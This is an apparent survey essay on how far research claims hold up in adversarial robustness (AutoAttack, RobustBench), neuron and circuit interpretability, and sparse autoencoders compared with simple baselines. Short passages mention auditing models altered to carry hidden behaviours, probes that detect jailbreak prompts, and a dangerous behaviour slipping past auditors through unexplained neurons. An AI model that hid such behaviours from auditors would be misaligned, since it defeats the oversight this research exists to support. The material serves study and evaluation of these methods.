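Tailoring an attack to every new defence takes skilled people a lot of time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a quicker minimum test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss designed to keep its gradients from vanishing when the network is extremely confident. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

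Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, none with random components. They measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one model, and the difference for that model was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. They also tested nine randomized models, seven of which lost more than 10 points.

The typical drop among the 49 was only about four points, and 36 claims held up to within ten. That is a far better survival rate than two out of nine, probably because so many of these models used some form of adversarial training. But the failures were concentrated among the most impressive claims. In Croce and Hein's results, the four highest reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound were 68.7%, 66.9%, 62.5% and 60.6%. Under AutoAttack, these fell to 36.45%, 26.93%, 59.53% and 36.64%. Only the third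 held up, and the other three were below the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scored on the same test. A forecaster who picked the defence with the highest published accuracy would have chosen one that was worse than the method it was supposed to improve on.

The sample may also make the field look better than it is. Several authors did not answer Croce and Hein's request or could not provide a model or code, and nobody knows how their defences would have done.

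### RobustBench and the record since 2018

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers run the test themselves and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. If a new attack lowers a model's accuracy, the organisers post the lower figure.

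Croce and colleagues also restrict which models can enter their leaderboard. A model must have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time, and not run an optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude the main sources of obfuscated gradients. They may also exclude a good defence that is hard to test. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they preferred a narrow leaderboard with reliable figures.

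AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence's robustness. A defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, yet it had been doing better than attacks that do. This is one of the five warning signs, so Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack flag any model where it happens.

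The flag proved useful for one model from 2021. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as it stood in early 2024, including the flagged model's score of 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the highest on the board. An attack transferred from the network underlying the model cut its score to 64.20%, below the underlying network's own 66.56%.

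For each year from 2018 to 2023, the table gives the best figure on that leaderboard after such corrections. The later figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) and from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues.

| Year | Best new robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Main ingredients besides adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
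| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network and extra images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Better augmentation of the training images |
| 2022 | 65.79% | A redesigned network |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images and a modified network |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A very large network with sparser activity |
| 2025 | 74.97% | A vision transformer and synthetic images |
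| 2026 | No new record by July | |

The record rose by 31 points in six years, with 22 of those points coming in the first two years, and the gains have lasted. For the three models that led RobustBench at one point in 2021, the strongest outside attack lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.06 points. On Madry and colleagues' model, which researchers have attacked for years, the two best attacks differed by 0.03 points. By contrast, a 2019 paper claimed 68.7%, but no model on the leaderboard passed that level until 2023.

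RobustBench deserves only part of the credit, because the re-tests and published guidelines were pushing researchers in the same direction, but it gave them a shared baseline that a new defence had to beat under an attack its designers had not chosen. The best models still use adversarial training, helped by more data and bigger networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% on pictures 32 pixels wide.

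The lack of improvement since 2024 is hard to interpret. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard from after that year, and Wu and colleagues' transformer came within a third of a point of the record, so researchers may have lost interest as well as run into difficulty. Models also have less room to improve than the gap to 100% suggests. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth no longer matched their original label. The researchers used scaling laws to predict that models will level off near the same figure.

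### What the robust-accuracy figure leaves out

Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, and papers often omit the undefended baseline that would show by how much. Bunzel found that, on unaltered images, 98 defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust model classifies 93.6% correctly, which would look excellent without that comparison.

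The figure also depends on the bound and the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Wu and colleagues' best model reached only 44.07%. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in use, where an attacker may rotate an image, change its colours or stick a patch on it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training against one kind of change does not generalise to others.

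Salvatore and colleagues suggest why the problem has been so hard to solve. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 of these dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, so they fill nearly the whole space, and every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, this number was lower for the more robust ones, but even for the most robust it was far above 20. This correlation does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

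### Certified defences

Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a set limit will alter the model's answer on a given image. The share of images the model classifies correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and no later attack within the same limit can reduce accuracy below it. The true figure lies between that share and the model's accuracy under the best attack so far.

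Certification has come with much lower accuracy. A certified CIFAR-10 model from 2020 has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at the usual bound and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. Attacks alone could not establish that. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. In the same year, the best model without a certificate classified 91.10% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 65.87% against the strongest known attacks.

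Certificates have worked much better on handwritten digits. One model in Croce and Hein's re-test had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%. Its authors had reported 96.38% under their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. Like most authors' attacks, theirs had overstated the model's robustness, but its accuracy stayed above the level they had proved.

A common approach for harder images is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the most frequent answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that this method needs a lot of extra computation and that its proofs of robustness typically cover only changes smaller than those people would fail to notice. An attacker can therefore exceed that limit and still produce an image that looks unaltered.

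## Neurons and circuits: from single examples to repeated measurement

Anyone who attacks a classifier can check the result against the photograph's label, but researchers who look inside a network have no such labels. Some of their most influential ideas started with one or two neurons that looked interesting.

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a single number, its activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed to understand networks piece by piece, starting with neurons. In their terms, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, though a single neuron is often enough. A circuit is a set of features and the weights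 that connect them.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" deals mostly with the image classifier InceptionV1. Its best evidence concerns neurons that detect curves, for which it gives seven arguments. The photographs that excited these neurons most contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves also excited them, but straight lines did not. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle took over. The researchers also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original.

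### A car among the dogs

In a later layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. It connects to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, though the researchers had expected to find another car neuron there.

This was odd, because the network already had a clean car detector and had apparently mixed it up with something else. Olah and colleagues called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that the network was saving space. Suppose it stores "car" as a direction u and "dog" as a direction v, each of length one. A picture contains a car with strength c and a dog with strength d, so the layer's activity is cu + dv. A later neuron that reads along u then receives

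(cu + dv) · u = c + d(u · v)

The second term is interference from the dog. It is small if the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and it vanishes if the picture contains no dog. A layer of n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network that still works with a little interference could therefore store far more features than it has neurons.

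If networks do this, studying neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand them, because each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split the first network's activity into separate features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model.

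The evidence for superposition in "Zoom In" was much thinner than the evidence for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues listed superposition among the patterns they had seen "over and over", but the example they gave was the car circuit. They also described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition was supposed to explain why such polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, but finding one did not show that the explanation was right.

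### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, disowned the car circuit he had found with Olah in 2019. He wrote that it was the only circuit of its kind the two had shown and the only one he had ever seen, and that he knew of no other published since.

He also thinks they misread it. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should recover it from their combination, as in the formula above. Cammarata says none does. He now attributes the connections to ordinary generalization.

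The interpretation of the polysemantic neuron has undergone a similar reversal. In 2020 Olah and colleagues insisted that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. Cammarata now holds that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The photographs that excite the neuron are consistent with both explanations. Testing it on a V shape alone or on a cat's face with the V removed would help to distinguish them.

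Losing the car circuit as evidence weakens the case for superposition, but the theory had gained other support. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data and showed that the networks could store more features than they had neurons. This does not prove that large networks do the same in their neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. She does not expect it in the neurons of the MLP blocks, the layers between the attention layers. She argues that interference everywhere would cause too much noise and that the need to save space is much greater in the residual stream. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while superposition remains a problem for anyone studying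 the rest of the model.

Researchers also can't assume that directions are the meaningful units. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a language model towards four different tasks, and it did so when added to the model's activity at four different strengths. Because the vector was trained to do this, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary directions have different effects at different strengths. But it is still a good reason not to assume that a direction has one meaning.

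### What the 90% rests on

Cammarata replaced the old claim that examples exist with an estimate of how common they are. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary. A footnote adds that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing". In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were relatively small. He had removed the single score from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without it.

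What Cammarata calls recursive generalization shows how much the definition matters. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs.

Another neuron responds to the Titanic, and an automated tool reported that it had unrelated functions as well. On inspection, it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier words. Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated functions almost always turn out to be related in this way. That may well be true, but rechecking only the apparent failures can only raise the score. Some of the neurons with tidy labels might also turn out to have a second function if they were rechecked.

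The contrast with older figures is also less informative than it looks. By Cammarata's account, an OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, and the median neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of a possible 14. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so a forecaster who drew a trend line from 1.7% to 90% would be combining the effects of all three changes.

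Some other researchers were not persuaded. In the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, but this figure needs a definition at least as much as Cammarata's does. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the overall picture. Cammarata himself concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

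### Neuron descriptions under test

Tidy labels for neurons can mislead because a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which texts researchers use. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, by the usual method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common. A neuron often seemed to represent one simple idea, but when the researchers used a different collection of texts, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. They called this an interpretability illusion and traced it partly to the narrowness of each collection. They found the same illusion when they studied directions, which are combinations of neuron activations.

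Automating the method made it possible to score descriptions in bulk. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, based on passages that strongly activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages, and the description's score measured how closely the predictions tracked the real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

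Even the most confident descriptions of neurons deserve a discount. Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons responded to all the texts that fitted their descriptions and to no others, and whether changing a neuron's activity altered the model's behaviour as its description implied. The most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described produced little or none of the implied effect.

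Cammarata's colleagues have now run tests of both kinds on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, though, because most random text is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test.

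In a second, more impressive result, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then fed in activations simulated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The figure applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

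These results will mean more once someone repeats them on other texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents produced them, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' experience with BERT, this seems the right question. For safety work, the unusual texts matter most, since a model is most likely to behave unexpectedly on them.

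### Repeating one number on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues also report that the model needs few of its neurons at any one time. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

Within three weeks somebody had tried this elsewhere. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token, a word or piece of a word. The share fell as models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, showed the same trend:

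| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The original figure of 7.8% also looks somewhat less striking on closer inspection. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts, plus one shared expert that is always on. They left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

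The sparsity finding still holds, but the effect is smaller. The title of inneratom-ai's post goes beyond that finding, since a model could need many neurons and each could still have a clear job. A promised study that would label neurons to test the 90% claim has not appeared.

Even a high rate of understanding can leave many neurons unexplained. Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B implies that about 3% of its neurons are not understood. If the same were true of the largest Gemma model, which needs 286,000 neurons per token, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would be involved in processing each token. If a dangerous behaviour ran through a few of those, an auditor who understood the other 97% could miss it.

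Research by other groups supports a milder version of Cammarata's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, though it would look polysemantic if judged only by the topics that make it fire.

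This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still have different jobs at different times. But it is a rate from a sample, and it comes from a programme at Anthropic, not Goodfire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who has labelled examples should probably use a classifier. Neurons have an advantage when there are no labels, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models altered by further training.

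### How to score a circuit

Circuits in language models raise a further difficulty because a circuit's score depends on the method used to remove the rest of the model.

Kevin Wang and colleagues set the pattern in 2022 with a study of GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", the model fills in "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. The heads seemed to find all the names, discard any that appeared twice and output the one left over.

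They tested the circuit on many sentences built from templates. Let F be the average amount by which the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is then

F(circuit alone) / F(whole model)

This came to about 87%, so the circuit accounted for most of the behavior. That figure is far better evidence than a diagram and a few sentences would have been.

To measure the "circuit alone", researchers have to switch off everything else. They can set the other components to zero, to their average activity or to their activity on a different sentence. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences with unrelated names. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues varied choices like these and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes. A score of 87% therefore depends on the testing method as well as the circuit. *Explanation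 Multiplicity* points to the same problem, since most pairs of defensible analyses in it disagreed about which parts of a model mattered.

The choice of sentences matters too. Suppose the model must complete a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. The rule discards Bob and Charlie, because both names appear twice, and answers "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The circuit may be real for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but their rule does not explain this answer.

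Testing a circuit by intervening in the model can also mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. Circuits therefore need the same control test that some saliency maps failed.

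### A quarter of the prompts

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model far larger than GPT-2 small. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took from one prompt to its answer. The researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, made of features that people can read more easily. For each prompt, they then calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak connections.

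When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model appeared to activate features for Texas and then answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model took at least one intermediate step on this prompt, because changing that step changed the answer in the predicted way.

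Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their published cases were all successes, and that their graphs had given them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A measured success rate is more useful to a forecaster than another case study, because a forecaster can't tell from a set of good examples how often the method works. If it works on a quarter of prompts, collecting ten good examples would take about forty prompts.

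Whether a 25% success rate is good enough depends on the use. If prompts succeed or fail independently, a researcher who tries five has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of learning something from at least one, which is plenty for finding ideas about how models work. An auditor who needs to understand all five has about a one in a thousand chance (0.25⁵). In practice, similar prompts tend to fail together, so the results would not be independent, but the gap would still be large.

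A quarter is probably too high a starting estimate for prompts that somebody else picks, because Lindsey and colleagues chose which prompts to try and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. A satisfying insight can also be wrong, and they acknowledged that even their successes covered only a small part of what the model did.

However, that success rate comes from the tools of early 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This avoids the risk that a replacement model works differently from the original. It may also raise the share of prompts that researchers can explain, but a forecaster should wait for a new success rate, measured on prompts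 fixed in advance, before moving far from the old one.

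## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple baselines

Before this return to neurons, many interpretability researchers spent about two years on sparse autoencoders, hoping to separate the features that superposition had supposedly mixed together.

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy its input. Here the input x is a language model's activity at one layer for one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

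z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

The autoencoder learns A, a, B and b during training, while f sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of B is that feature's direction. Training minimises

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activity and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths in z times a constant λ, so using many features at once raises the loss.

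Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity (3, 4) exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. If that feature fires mostly on texts about bridges, a researcher (or, more often, another language model) labels it "bridges".

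Real autoencoders are much bigger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time. The loss doesn't reward features for making sense to a person or for being used by the model, so researchers have to check both separately.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Excitement about sparse autoencoders began in September and October 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a study of a one-layer model by Bricken and colleagues reported features with clear meanings, such as DNA sequences and legal language. In a control test by Bricken and colleagues, features from a random one-layer network scored worse than those from a trained one.

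Some early examples included a comparison with a baseline. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described a single feature for anger that steered a small model better than an existing method did. The same researchers got more mixed results when steering toward weddings.

In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day, and it mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything. In *On the practical applications of AI interpretability*, Jiang recalls a great deal of excitement both in the field and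 outside it.

The demonstration showed that an autoencoder trained without labels had found a direction that tracked one recognisable concept, and that turning it up changed what Claude wrote in a way that fitted the concept. This is very unlikely to be chance, even with 34 million features to choose from.

The Golden Gate Claude demonstration didn't show what share of the autoencoder's other features were as clear as the bridge feature. It also didn't show that an autoencoder is a good way to control a model, because it included no baseline. The obvious baseline is a prompt, since anyone could have made Claude talk about the bridge by asking it to.

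### Sixteen months to a strong baseline

The first large comparison with strong baselines came in January 2025, about sixteen months after the first papers and eight months after the Golden Gate demonstration. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions two narrower tests from 2024. Autoencoder features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography in one test, and worse than baselines at making a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons in the other. If these tests count, the first comparison came about a year after the first papers.

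Kantamneni and colleagues also list three promising results on practical tasks, but each was a detailed study of a single example.

Researchers published at least seven redesigned autoencoders between April and December 2024, which looked like steady progress. They judged the designs largely by how well each one reconstructed a model's activity from a few features. When Kantamneni and colleagues later tested the designs on practical classification tasks, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. A forecaster who extrapolated from the reconstruction figures would have relied on a measure only loosely connected to usefulness.

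### Steering with a prompt

The January 2025 comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), was a benchmark for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text. It covered 500 concepts at each of four layers, two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, which should have helped the autoencoders.

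The researchers steered with a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. A model that mentions a bridge in every answer, whatever the request, would therefore probably score badly.

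The measure for detection was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method scores a random text containing the concept higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One of the simplest methods in the comparison is difference in means. It needs labelled examples and a subtraction:

w = (average activity with the concept) − (average activity without it)

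| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting outscored the autoencoder at steering by 0.729 points. Its win rate across individual concepts was 94.5%, counting ties as half a win. The task was hard for every method, since even prompting scored less than half the maximum.

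Difference in means beat the autoencoder at detection by 0.247. Most of that gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, so the autoencoder often had a suitable feature, but the labels pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. Poor labels don't explain all of it, because the better-chosen features still detected concepts only about as well as a method that counts words, and they steered no better than before.

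### Probes for harmful intent and 113 other tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activity, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 such yes-or-no tasks. They trained some probes on the raw activity, mostly with standard methods such as logistic regression, and others on 16 or 128 autoencoder features.

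The researchers tested whether adding autoencoders would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on fresh data. When autoencoders were added to the options, this procedure picked them on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no meaningful improvement there either.

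Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in October 2024, using one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues worked out how such a result could arise:

- When both kinds of probe read only the last token of a prompt, autoencoders beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks.
- When the autoencoder probe could draw on the whole prompt but the baseline still read only the last token, autoencoders won 19.6% of the time.
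- When the baseline could also draw on the whole prompt, that fell to 8.7%.

So more than half of the wins in the second comparison depended on a weak baseline.

Unlike the Golden Gate feature, a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms did not work well across languages. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature was detecting an English phrase. This is also a single example, from a smaller model than Claude, but the label misled in the same way as the neuron descriptions for BERT.

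In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for a task closer to safety work, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They used 4,046 training prompts, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. Before starting, they predicted that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would work better on the new prompts because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

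A linear probe on the raw activity had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activity. Its AUC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower than with the original activity, so the copy had lost some of the relevant information.

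Because the baseline scored 0.999, autoencoders could not have done meaningfully better on this test. The result is good evidence that they are unnecessary for this task, but much weaker evidence about harder ones. The comparison was also slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. An autoencoder feature for question marks led the researchers to realise that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

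The two probing studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as fully independent. AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford and reached a similar conclusion on different tasks.

### Readable features in random networks

The saliency-map test has an equivalent for autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored each description by whether it helped a model identify the tokens on which the feature fired.

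In many settings the random and trained models got similar scores. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that an autoencoder can learn to recognise a word in a random network because the network scrambles that word in much the same way each time. One feature was easy to describe even though it came from an untrained network. It fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes.

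Heap and colleagues' title overstates their finding. They found larger differences between trained and random models when the models were small, which fits Bricken and colleagues' successful control test on one layer. In the trained models, features in later layers also responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from a trained model than from a random one, but a high average score does not show that the features represent learned concepts.

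Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. But in at least one version, the randomized part could still learn a good deal, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points.

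Their other experiment is easier to interpret because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They made artificial activity from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is bad for safety because the feature an auditor most needs to find may rarely fire.

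### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Most of these tests start with a concept somebody has already named. A researcher who can collect examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them and has little need for an autoencoder. But an autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) takes this view and gives some examples. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that seemed to track whether a model knew anything about a person or thing. Turning these features up or down made the model invent facts or say "I don't know" to simple questions, which is reasonable evidence that the features matter.

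One sparse autoencoder feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, and another revealed that AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end in a full stop. They later used logistic regression, a simpler method, to find both problems. However, the grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

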